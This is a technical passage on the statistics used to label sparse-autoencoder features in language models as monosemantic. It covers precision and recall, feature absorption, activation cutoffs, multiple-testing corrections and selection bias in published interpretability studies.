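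A feature can have very high precision for one token and still respond to something unrelated. Suppose that 950 of the activations were on " bank" and the other 50 on " violin", which also occurs 2,000 times in the corpus. Precision for " bank" would be 95% and the enrichment ratio 475, close to its maximum of 500. But the 50 activations on " violin" are 25 times as many as expected by chance, so the feature responds to two unrelated things, and an analysis that kept only the top-scoring token would miss the second.

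Low precision for a single token isn't evidence against monosemanticity, since one concept can be spread over many tokens. Even for a feature about one word, precision depends on whether the researcher counts "Bank", " bank" and " BANK" together. It makes sense to list every enriched token, combine the counts for variants of the same word, and then read a sample of the remaining activations.

### Testing a feature for Arabic script

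Bricken and colleagues checked precision and recall separately for the Arabic-script feature in their small model, calling them specificity and sensitivity respectively. In medical statistics, specificity instead means d/(b+d), the share of negative cases that a test correctly marks negative. That measure is useless here because almost any feature is inactive on almost all tokens. Even Pair B would have a specificity of about 99%.

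Since no single token stands for Arabic script, they gave each position a score for how strongly the text up to that point indicated Arabic script. For a string s that ends at the position, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})},$$

where the two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, and it is also the PMI between the string and the script. This makes it the logarithm of an enrichment ratio, with a string of text where the feature would normally be.

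The right-hand side is easy to estimate, because Arabic characters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string came from those blocks, and to one in ten billion if any did not. For a token that was only part of a character, they sampled its occurrences and used the share that was Arabic. Because a feature can respond to earlier text as well as the current token, they tried strings of different lengths and kept the highest score.

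The feature's overall precision was 81%, but it was only 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so these percentages correspond to enrichment ratios of about 620, 190 and 750, out of a possible 770. In the weakest range, the ratio was nearly as high as Pair A's even though three out of four activations were on non-Arabic tokens.

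Some of the apparent errors may come from the scoring, which counted punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. Bricken and colleagues found a clearer case in a feature for DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The feature fired on sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or gaps, but their score missed those sequences. The token "CAT" can be part of a sequence or a word in capitals, so they always scored at least two tokens together.

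The Arabic feature's recall was lower. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When a character was split into two tokens, the main feature fired only on the second and a third feature fired on the first.

Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the score over 40 million tokens, as a joint measure of precision and recall. This is similar to phi, but it also takes the strength of activation into account. If the activity and the score were both yes-or-no variables, a precision of 81% and a correlation of 0.74 would imply a recall of about two-thirds, but they aren't, so this is only a rough estimate.

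This is a good test, but it was only possible because a program can recognise Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues chose their examples for that reason, and say it would be hard to write a similar score for most features, such as a feature for text about fantasy games.

### Missing occurrences and feature absorption

A feature can fail to fire on part of its concept because a narrower feature covers that part, as the second Arabic feature did on "al-". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this problem systematically in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letter of a word as a concept that is easy to check.

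"A is for Absorption" gave the model Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and recorded the model's activations on that word. For each letter, it trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the activations. It then found the SAE feature that best matched each probe and measured that feature's precision and recall. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. SAEs with few active features per position tended to have high precision and low recall for first letters, while those with many active features tended to have low precision and high recall.

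One feature appeared to fire on words that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.81, whereas Pair A's would be 0.27. But the feature did not fire on " short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Instead, a feature that responded to variants such as "short" and "SHORT" fired on it.

This second feature also contained some of the "starts with S" direction. It was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main feature was, but it was about five times as active on " short", so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed it from the model's activity, the model's preference for the letter S over other letters fell sharply. Removing only the part of the feature unrelated to "starts with S" had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the "short" feature has absorbed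 part of the more general one.

The cause lies in how SAEs learn. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short". On the word " short" the model's activity contains u + v. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features there, with a total activation of 2. But if the "short" feature's direction is u + v, that feature can rebuild the activity alone, with an activation of 1. The "starts with S" feature then only has to stay silent whenever v is present. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty on activations is smaller. (If every direction must have length 1, the total is about 1.41 instead of 1, which is still a saving.)

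Chanin and colleagues prove this for a family of SAEs in which a parameter δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both concepts and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the penalty falls as δ rises, so training favours absorption whenever the narrower concept occurs at all.

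They also produced absorption in an artificial dataset with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of cases, occurred only alongside a more general one, present in 25%. The SAE's feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present. Its precision would still be perfect, but its recall would be 80%. When the strength of the general concept varied, its feature sometimes fired very weakly instead of not at all, so the measured recall would depend on the activation threshold.

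Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure is deliberately strict, counting a case only if none of the main features activate and one other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling. However, first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because every word that has its own feature also has a first letter.

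Absorption causes two problems for labels based on token counts. First, it can lower recall. Pair A's feature misses 1,600 of the 2,000 occurrences of " bank", and some of these might belong to narrower features, such as one for the West Bank. The low recall would then reflect how the SAE has divided up the word, but we can't tell from the table whether this has happened. Second, and more awkwardly, a label can correctly describe when a feature fires but leave out part of what it does. A count would probably give the "short" feature excellent precision and recall for variants of "short", but the label would omit "starts with S", which the feature also contributes to the model's activity.

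A feature can miss occurrences for reasons other than absorption. In another of these SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Neither has high recall for the letter in general, but the split is easy to understand and a researcher can use both features. Chanin and colleagues call gaps absorption only when they look arbitrary.

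### Sensitivity without a label

Measuring recall requires a list of the places where the feature should fire. For concepts that no program can recognise, Tian and colleagues used a substitute. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fires. The researchers left a description of the feature out of the request because a poor description could make a good feature look insensitive.

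They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. That left 2,061 features, most of which scored well. Among the 1,347 that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

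Some generated passages might have failed to activate the feature because the language model wrote bad imitations. To check, human judges compared passages with real examples, without knowing where each one came from. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. They judged only one of the 62 failed passages to be unrelated.

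Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. "Many" seems strong for 82 out of 1,347, or about 6%, and ten passages per feature is a small sample. A feature that fires on 80% of similar passages would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time by chance. Chance is a much harder explanation to accept for the 23 features that scored 0.2 or below. But the test excluded 79% of the sampled features, mainly rare ones and those that depend on longer context, so the share with poor sensitivity among all features could be quite different.

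The finding about dictionary size is firmer. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size grew among smaller SAEs of seven different designs. Features in larger dictionaries are often more specific, which makes them easier to name after a token, but this evidence suggests they also miss more of the text that their names describe.

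## Choosing cutoffs: activation level, minimum counts, significance and enrichment

Precision, recall and enrichment are matters of degree, so classifying features as monosemantic or not requires cutoffs. A researcher has to decide how strong an activation must be to count, how many activations a feature needs to be judged, how small the p-value must be and how large the enrichment must be. These choices can change the share of a dictionary's features that qualify as monosemantic from almost none to over a third.

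### Activation level

The simplest threshold is zero, which counts every activation, however weak. But weak activations tend to fit a feature's label less well than strong ones.

Templeton and colleagues measured this for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They took about 1,000 activations of each feature and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the feature's description matched the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). Ratings were high where the feature fired strongly and fell as activation weakened. The bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

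The researchers chose these features because they were easy to describe, so the ratings don't show how specific a typical feature is. But the precision of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature followed the same pattern.

Whether to discard weak activations depends on why they fit the feature's label less well than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present. A feature may also respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas, in which case discarding the weak activations makes it look narrower than it is. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and they found that setting small activations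 to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. That is a fair reason to ignore the weakest activations, but not to ignore everything below, say, half the maximum.

A high threshold also narrows the claim to a feature's strong activations. Suppose 190 of Pair A's 200 strongest activations, out of 1,000, are on " bank". If we count only those 200, precision rises from 40% to 95% and the enrichment ratio from 200 to 475, while recall falls from 20% to 9.5%. The feature is the same, but the new figures leave out its weaker activations, and monosemanticity, as Yan and colleagues defined it, concerns every input that activates the feature.

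Activation scales differ between features, so the same threshold can be strict for one and lenient for another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often features were active in reasoning text and in ordinary text. It set the threshold at half the standard deviation of baseline activation, with a minimum of 0.01.

### Measures that use activation strength

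It is also possible to skip the threshold and work with the activation values themselves. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for ordinary neurons rather than SAE features. They calculated how much of the variance in a neuron's activation v a label explains:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

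Here y is 1 where the token is present and 0 elsewhere, β is the token's share of all positions, and σ² is the variance. The result is 1 if the neuron has one fixed activation on the token and another everywhere else, and 0 if its average activation is the same on the token as elsewhere.

For a feature that is either on or off, this measure equals phi squared, which is about 0.08 for Pair A. If Pair A's feature instead activates at 10 on each of its 400 " bank" hits and at 1 on each of the 600 other tokens it fires on, the measure rises to about 0.20, almost exactly what it would be if those 600 activations were zero. The 1,600 occurrences of " bank" that the feature misses still lower the measure.

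Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred such tests on neurons that recurred in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires nearly every time one specific word or word piece occurs and hardly ever otherwise. Most of these were in the first two layers. When the researchers shifted the labels by one position, they also found neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. Someone who tested only the current token would mislabel these neurons or leave them unlabeled.

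Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, measured how widely a unit's activation spreads over the vocabulary. They built language models in which only the 64 strongest units in most layers stay active, so that the model's own units would behave like SAE features. For each unit they found the share p_d of its total activation that falls on each token type d, and calculated the token entropy:

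$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d .$$

Low entropy means that a few tokens account for most of the activation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 10.4. In an ordinary 24-layer model, entropy was between 9.3 and 9.5 in the earliest layers, then dropped sharply and climbed back to 8 or 9 near the output. In the sparse layers of the new models, it stayed between 6 and 7. If the logarithm is natural, a unit with that entropy is about as selective as one that spreads its activation evenly over 400 to 1,100 tokens. These units are more selective than ordinary ones, but the typical unit is still far from responding to only one token.

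Token entropy gives common tokens more weight, because each token's total activation grows with the number of times it occurs. If a feature has an activation of 1 on every " the" and 10 on every " bank", then in the million-position corpus " the" contributes 50,000 and " bank" 20,000, so " the" accounts for 71% of the activation. If we average over each token's occurrences instead, " bank" accounts for 91%. Totals are better for describing which tokens usually activate the feature, and averages for describing which tokens activate it most strongly. Ma and colleagues rank tokens by their averages, so a token that occurs only once can rank first if the feature happens to fire strongly on it.

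Entropy also doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. A feature that splits its activation equally between " bank" and " violin" has the same entropy as one that splits it equally between " bank" and " Bank". Takahashi and colleagues therefore added a measure they call semantic entropy. They select the tokens with the highest average activation, calculate how similar each pair is in the model's embeddings, sort the similarities into bins and take the entropy over the bins. They take a low value as a sign that the tokens belong together. But the value would also be low if the tokens were all about equally unrelated, because their similarities would again fall into few bins.

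All of these measures still need a cutoff. Gurnee and colleagues, who measured how closely a neuron matches neurons in other training runs, acknowledged that there was "no principled threshold" and used 0.5, which 1,253 of 98,304 neurons exceeded.

### Minimum counts

Suppose a token makes up 0.1% of all positions and a feature is active five times. The probability that at least one activation falls on the token by chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.005, so a single hit is significant at the 0.01 level. One hit also gives an enrichment ratio of 200, the same as Pair A's, although Pair A has 400 hits.

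Three hits out of five would have a probability of about one in 100 million by chance, but the precision would still be uncertain. The estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, of about 23% to 88%. Even with five hits out of five, the lower end of the interval would be only about 57%. With 60 hits out of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%. These intervals assume that the activations are independent, and five activations in the same document probably provide less evidence than five in different documents.

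If the label depends on whether a feature's precision is above half, a minimum of around 100 activations seems reasonable. However, a feature that fires once in a million positions would need about 100 million positions of text to reach it.

Published minimums are often much lower. Cho and colleagues excluded features with fewer than five active positions when measuring how removing a feature affects the model's predictions. Ma and colleagues required two-token sequences to occur at least three times, and three-token sequences at least twice, before ranking them by average activation. Minimums this low are enough for listing candidates, but not for estimating precision.

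A minimum count can also change the reported percentage of monosemantic features, because researchers usually drop features below it from the denominator as well as the numerator. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were never active in ten million tokens. If 10% of the remaining features in each SAE were monosemantic, they would make up 9.8%, 6.5% and 3.5% of all its features. A researcher who excluded the inactive features could report that dictionary size doesn't affect monosemanticity, while one who included them could report that monosemanticity falls by almost two-thirds from the smallest SAE to the largest.

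The share of active features is more useful for predicting what a feature that fires is probably like, and the share of the whole dictionary is more useful for estimating how much of the SAE is usable. The excluded features may also differ from the rest. Features for narrow concepts tend to fire rarely, so a high minimum count could remove some of the best candidates for monosemanticity along with the features that fire too rarely to judge.

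### Significance and enrichment together

A significance cutoff alone would keep Pair B, whose enrichment ratio is only 1.2. With only an enrichment cutoff, chance co-occurrences can pass. If a token makes up 1% of all positions and a feature is active 20 times, being active on that token just once gives an enrichment ratio of 5, but a feature firing at random would do so at least once 18% of the time.

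A rule that requires both a p-value below 0.01 and a ratio of at least 2 rejects both of these and keeps Pair A. But it also keeps Pair C, a single coincidence with an exact p-value of 0.0002 and a ratio of 5,000. To reject Pair C, we need either a minimum number of overlaps or a much stricter significance level, which we need anyway because we are running many tests.

Which cutoff matters most depends on how often the feature is active. In a large corpus, almost any association of a frequently active feature is significant, so the enrichment cutoff does nearly all the filtering. For a rarely active feature, one activation on a rare token produces an enormous enrichment ratio, so the enrichment cutoff excludes almost nothing and the minimum-count and significance cutoffs have to do the filtering. A pair can also pass all of these cutoffs with low precision. Pair A passes them even though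 60% of its feature's activations fall on other tokens, so calling a feature monosemantic for one token requires a precision cutoff as well.

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues used three criteria to find features that distinguish reasoning text from other text. A feature's average activation had to be at least 0.3 standard deviations higher on reasoning text, with a p-value of at most 0.01 after correction for multiple tests. A random reasoning sample also had to activate the feature more strongly than a random non-reasoning sample at least 60% of the time.

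They also checked how much their results depended on the measure used to rank features. They took the top 100 features by standardised difference, by the probability behind the 60% criterion and by the ratio of activation frequencies. The three sets overlapped substantially, and in each set between 90% and 96% of the features responded to tokens inserted into ordinary text. They added 0.01 to both frequencies before taking the ratio, so a feature active in 0.1% of reasoning samples and in no others would have a ratio of 1.1 instead of infinity. Like a minimum count, this helps keep rarely active features from ranking highly.

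### Why round cutoffs need a sensitivity table

Cutoffs such as a p-value of 0.01, an enrichment ratio of 2 or a precision of 50% are arbitrary. If features fell into two well-separated groups, any cutoff between the groups would give the same answer. If they form a continuum, a small change in the cutoff can reclassify many of them. A sensitivity table shows readers which is the case by repeating the count at several cutoffs.

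Cho and colleagues provide one for GPT-2 Small. The first two columns below vary two of their conditions: the gap between a feature's two highest activations, as a share of the highest, and one token's share of the top 20 places. The last column gives the share of features whose automatically written description contains the top token. The percentages of all features are recalculated with all twelve layers in the denominator.

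| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete words only | Features | Share of all 294,912 | Description contains token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.40 | No | 12,847 | 4.4% | 41% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | No | 7,171 | 2.4% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No | 5,412 | 1.8% | 58% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | No | 4,227 | 1.4% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% | 81% |

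The published percentages run from 29.2% for the second row to 0.60% for the last. They are twelve times as high because they are based on the width of a single layer.

The count falls by a factor of 87 from the first row to the last. The largest drop comes from the complete-word condition, which has little to do with monosemanticity and hardly changes how often the description contains the token. Raising the other two cutoffs in the last row removes far fewer features and improves that rate much more. Cho and colleagues describe their qualitative findings as robust to the choice of thresholds. Their finding that single-token features point in more similar directions than other features does hold in every row, but the percentage of single-token features depends heavily on the thresholds.

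The gap ratio is an odd criterion because it doesn't require the two highest activations to fall on different tokens. A feature that fired equally strongly on every " bank" would have a gap of zero and fail. The cutoff of 0.3 is also lenient. When activation is divided at random among 20 tokens, the 99th percentile of the gap ratio is 0.77, so more than 1% of random patterns would pass a cutoff of 0.3. Cho and colleagues consider their cutoff conservative because it is well below 0.77.

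The source of the activation data also affects the count. When Cho and colleagues applied the same gap, purity and word conditions to a new export of each feature's strongest activations, they counted 219 features using the top 5 places, 171 using the top 7 and 164 using the top 10. The 364 in the table came from the top 20 places in an older export, and the researchers warn that the two exports are not on a common scale.

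The same cutoff can also have very different effects on differently trained SAEs. Gap ratios reached 0.76 in GemmaScope, a family of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, but only 0.17 in LlamaScope, a family for Llama models, so a cutoff of 0.3 excludes every LlamaScope feature. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a conversion step that changed the distribution of activations. They then identified 2,872 single-token features across 32 layers of LlamaScope by comparing feature directions with the model's token embeddings. Each of these features fired on its token at least once in the test text.

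But this second method can't measure how common single-token features are. It selects only features in the top 1% of their layer by gap ratio, this time calculated from similarities to token embeddings, so it can never find more than about 1%. Cho and colleagues used it to compare eight SAEs of the same width on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Six of them had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token features, which they took as a sign that the activation function makes little difference on that layer. Such close agreement is weak evidence for this, because the method limits every SAE to about 1%.

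### Comparing published figures

Three recent papers give figures that look as if they could answer the question of how many features are about particular tokens:

| Paper | Features examined | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | All SAE features in GPT-2 Small | Gap of at least 0.3, purity of at least 0.6, complete word | 364 of 294,912 |
| *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* | Transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B | Fires on exactly one token type | 4 of 40,960 |
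| Ma and colleagues | 100 features per setting, selected for reasoning text | Over half of total activation on 30 tokens | 30% to 78% |

The models, text and definitions differ, so we can't conclude from the gap between 0.01% and 78% that one model has more monosemantic features than another.

The criterion in the transcoder study is extremely sensitive to the cutoff. Another 14,903 features fired on between 2 and 20 tokens, so allowing up to 20 tokens instead of one would raise the share of features that qualify from 0.01% to 36.4%. Another 45 features fired on all 2,413 tokens in the sample. The study gives no activation threshold or minimum count for this analysis. Without a threshold, one weak activation on a second token could disqualify a feature, and without a minimum count, a feature that fires only once in the whole sample could qualify. The result also depends on the amount of text,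 because adding text can only increase the number of different tokens a feature has fired on.

Ma and colleagues selected features for being more active on reasoning text, so their range isn't an estimate for the whole dictionary. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, 30% of the features selected with a set of difficult mathematics problems had over half their activation on 30 tokens, compared with 73% of those selected with a more general set of questions. Because they selected features separately for each dataset, the difference could come from the features or the text. Rare features also meet this criterion more easily, since any feature that fires on 30 or fewer token types has all of its activation on those tokens.

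The criteria can classify the same feature differently. A feature that fires strongly on " bank" and occasionally on " banks" could meet the criteria of Cho and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues, but not the transcoder study's. A feature that divides its activation equally among 25 unrelated tokens would meet only Ma and colleagues' criterion, which they use to measure dependence on particular tokens, not to define monosemanticity.

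## Testing millions of feature-token pairs

A p-value threshold of 0.01 is reasonable for a single feature-token pair chosen in advance, but labelling a whole dictionary requires far more tests. An SAE for one layer of GPT-2 Small can have 24,576 features, and the model's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 1.24 billion pairs. Even if no feature were related to any token, testing every pair at the 0.01 level could produce up to 12.4 million false positives.

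### Why the real number is smaller

The figure of 12.4 million comes from giving every test a 1% chance of a false positive. The chance is lower for tests on rare features and rare tokens, because an overlap has to be a whole number. In Pair C, where the feature is active 20 times and the token occurs 10 times in a million positions, an overlap of zero gives an exact p-value of 1 and an overlap of one gives 0.0002. No p-value in between is possible, so the chance of a false positive at the 0.01 level is only 0.0002.

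A feature that is active 20 times can't overlap with more than 20 different tokens. If it fires at random, testing it against the whole vocabulary gives at most 20 false positives, not the 503 expected if 1% of the 50,257 tests were false positives. A single overlap is significant at the 0.01 level if the token occurs about 500 times or fewer in the million positions. If such tokens make up half of the text, about 10 of the feature's 20 activations will fall on them, giving about 10 false positives. A dictionary made up entirely of such features would still produce about 250,000 false positives, compared with 12.4 million at the 1% rate.

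This protection depends on using an exact test. The chi-squared test makes single overlaps on rare tokens look far more significant than they are, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix those wrong p-values.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Under the Bonferroni correction, a pair is significant only if its p-value is at most α/m, where α is the significance level and m is the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests, at or below α, because each test has at most an α/m chance of a false positive and these m chances add up to at most α.

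Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never accepts fewer pairs. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), and so on. We accept pairs until a p-value exceeds its cutoff, then reject that pair and all later ones. The cutoff can rise because each accepted pair leaves one fewer that could be the first false positive.

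The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings declared significant. We again sort the p-values, compare the k-th smallest with a cutoff of αk/m, and find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cutoff. We then declare every pair up to that rank significant, including any that missed its own cutoff.

Here is an example with ten tests and α = 0.05:

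| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0230 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0400 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7–10 | 0.21 to 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.0125 to 0.05 | 0.035 to 0.050 |

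Six pairs are significant without correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the fourth pair, even though its p-value is above its own cutoff, because the fifth pair's p-value is below its cutoff.

For 1.24 billion pairs and α = 0.01, the Bonferroni cutoff is about 8 × 10⁻¹². Rare events can still pass because their p-values fall very quickly as overlaps accumulate. With Pair C's totals, two overlaps would give a p-value of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and fail, while three would give about 8 × 10⁻¹³ and pass. Holm's method changes little at this scale, since its cutoff rises by less than 0.1% even after a million pairs have passed.

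Pair A easily passes all three corrections. Pair B, whose feature fires slightly too often on " the", has a p-value of about 0.000004 and fails both Bonferroni and Holm. Whether it passes Benjamini-Hochberg depends on the other pairs. If about half a million of them have p-values at least as small, the cutoff at that rank is high enough for Pair B to pass.

The result also depends on which tests we group together. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, looked for features related to a model's answers on several tasks, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg within each task. The equivalent for token labels would be to apply it within each feature, across 50,257 tokens. With each of these analyses held to 1%, a feature unrelated to every token would still have up to a 1% chance of getting at least one false label. Across 24,576 such features, up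 to 246 could get false labels. If only 300 features in the dictionary had a real token association, almost half of the labelled features could be wrong. Applying the method to all pairs at once avoids this problem.

### When the tests are not independent

Tests on feature-token pairs depend on one another in at least two ways. Every activation falls on exactly one token, so the more of a feature's activations fall on " bank", the fewer are left for other tokens. Features can also be near-duplicates that fire at the same positions, so if one of them is associated with a token by chance, the others probably will be too.

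Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence between tests, but they lose power. Ten near-identical features provide little more information than one, yet Bonferroni still divides the significance level by ten times as many tests.

The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. Competition between tokens makes their tests negatively dependent, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply here. A stricter version divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m and is valid under any dependence. For 1.24 billion tests this sum is about 21.5, so a level of 0.01 becomes about 0.0005. Even where the original guarantee holds, it limits only the average share of findings that are false. Near-duplicate features make false findings arrive in clusters, so one dictionary may have almost none and another far more than 1%.

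Dependence between positions is more serious because it makes the individual p-values wrong. It was also the problem in Kilgarriff's experiment with randomly divided texts. Pair C's feature and token passed Bonferroni correction over 1.24 billion pairs with only three overlaps, and all three could come from a single document that mentions an obscure place name three times.

### Choosing a token and testing it on the same text

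Labelling a feature usually means picking the token with the highest score and then reporting that token's p-value and enrichment ratio. If both steps use the same text, the reported figures overstate the association between the token and the feature. The p-value is the probability that a token chosen in advance would overlap with the feature at least this much by chance, but we picked this token because its overlap was high.

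If tokens that occur ten times or fewer per million positions make up 5% of the text, a feature that fires at 20 random positions has a 64% chance of firing on at least one of them. The labelling procedure would choose that token and report an enrichment ratio of 5,000 or more, with a p-value of 0.0002 or less. Multiplying 0.0002 by the vocabulary size of 50,257 gives about 10, so if every token were as rare as Pair C's, we would expect about ten such coincidences for this one feature. Finding one is therefore no evidence that the feature responds to the token.

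Selection exaggerates real associations too. Suppose a feature responds equally to ten tokens, so each has a true precision of 10%. In a sample of 20 activations, we expect two per token, but the most frequent token will usually appear at least four times. We would name the feature after that token and report a precision of 20% or more.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) encountered the first of these problems with SAEs trained on two small Pythia models. It labelled each feature with the next token most enriched among its activations. The top tokens of the features it first selected occurred only 3 to 29 times, so the selection rule had to change. A low minimum count removes only the most extreme of these coincidences. Ma and colleagues required at least five occurrences when they listed the tokens that activated each feature most strongly, but Pair C's token occurs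 ten times and would have remained on the list.

To avoid selection bias, we can choose each feature's token on one sample and test it on another. Because the token is fixed in advance, the second sample gives unbiased estimates of precision and recall, and a valid p-value. We also run only one test per feature, which reduces the number of tests from 1.24 billion to 24,576 and raises the Bonferroni cutoff at the 0.01 level to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. We should assign whole documents to one sample or the other. If we split documents by position, the same obscure place name could appear in both halves of a document, and the samples would not be independent.

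Suppose we split Pair C's million positions in half. In the second half we would expect about ten activations, five occurrences of the token and 0.0001 overlaps by chance. The coincidence will almost certainly not recur, and a single overlap wouldn't pass the new cutoff anyway. A real association would need only two overlaps in the second half to pass, compared with three when we tested every pair on the full text.

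*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its text to train the SAEs, 20% to label features and 20% to test the effects of removing them. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and made all their measurements on another 1,755. Splitting the data mostly makes rare features and tokens harder to test. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 191 of the 600 selected features, almost a third, could not be tested because their labels occurred too rarely in the last part of the text.

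The same paper also tested its labelling rule on features that should fail it. For each of four combinations of model and layer, it constructed a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that almost never fired. None of the 16 reached the required enrichment ratio of 4. This usefully checks the whole procedure, including the choice of token, but the sample is small. A rule that accepted 17% of meaningless features would still reject 16 in a row about 5% of the time, and 17% of a dictionary of 24,576 is more than 4,000 features. The paper notes that its set of null features is limited.

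### Searching without a second sample

A researcher with too little data to split can instead correct for having tested many pairs. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) did this for the neurons of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. "Grandmother cell" is an old neuroscience term for a neuron that responds to a single concept. The concepts in this study were medical diagnosis codes, and the tasks were predictions about emergency patients, such as whether they would need intensive care.

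For each neuron and code, they measured mutual information and calculated the share p of neurons that had at least as much information about that code. The neuron's surprisal for the code is −log p, which is highest for the best neuron. Its selectivity is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C codes. The null hypothesis was exchangeability, meaning that no neuron has a special association with any code. If the scores are also independent and identically distributed, a selectivity of at least s has a probability of

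$$(1-s)^{C-1}.$$

They then multiplied the smaller of the two p-values, one for surprisal and one for selectivity, by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons. This Bonferroni correction covers two tests on every possible pair, so it already allows for having picked the best one.

For two of the four tasks, the best pair was significant after correction. A neuron associated with congenital abnormalities had a selectivity of 0.73 and a corrected p-value of about 0.000002, and one associated with transport accidents had a selectivity of 0.62 and a corrected p-value of 0.006. The best pairs for the other two tasks had corrected p-values of 0.89 and 1.00.

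Ranking the neurons discards so much information that surprisal can never be significant on its own. The smallest possible share is 1/N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is more than 1. The pair with a corrected p-value of 1.00 had the highest possible surprisal. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result, and that the independence assumption ignores the structure of the network's layers and the hierarchy of the diagnosis codes. Tokens would also violate this assumption, since " bank" and " banks" occur in similar contexts.

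*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* deals with dependence between features directly, using a method called Model-X knockoffs. The idea is to give each feature a synthetic double, its knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features, but the researcher generates them without looking at the labels, in this case whether a film review is positive or negative. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the features and knockoffs together. If feature j is irrelevant, it is no more likely to receive a large weight β than its knockoff is. The score

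$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative. A useful feature tends to have a large positive score.

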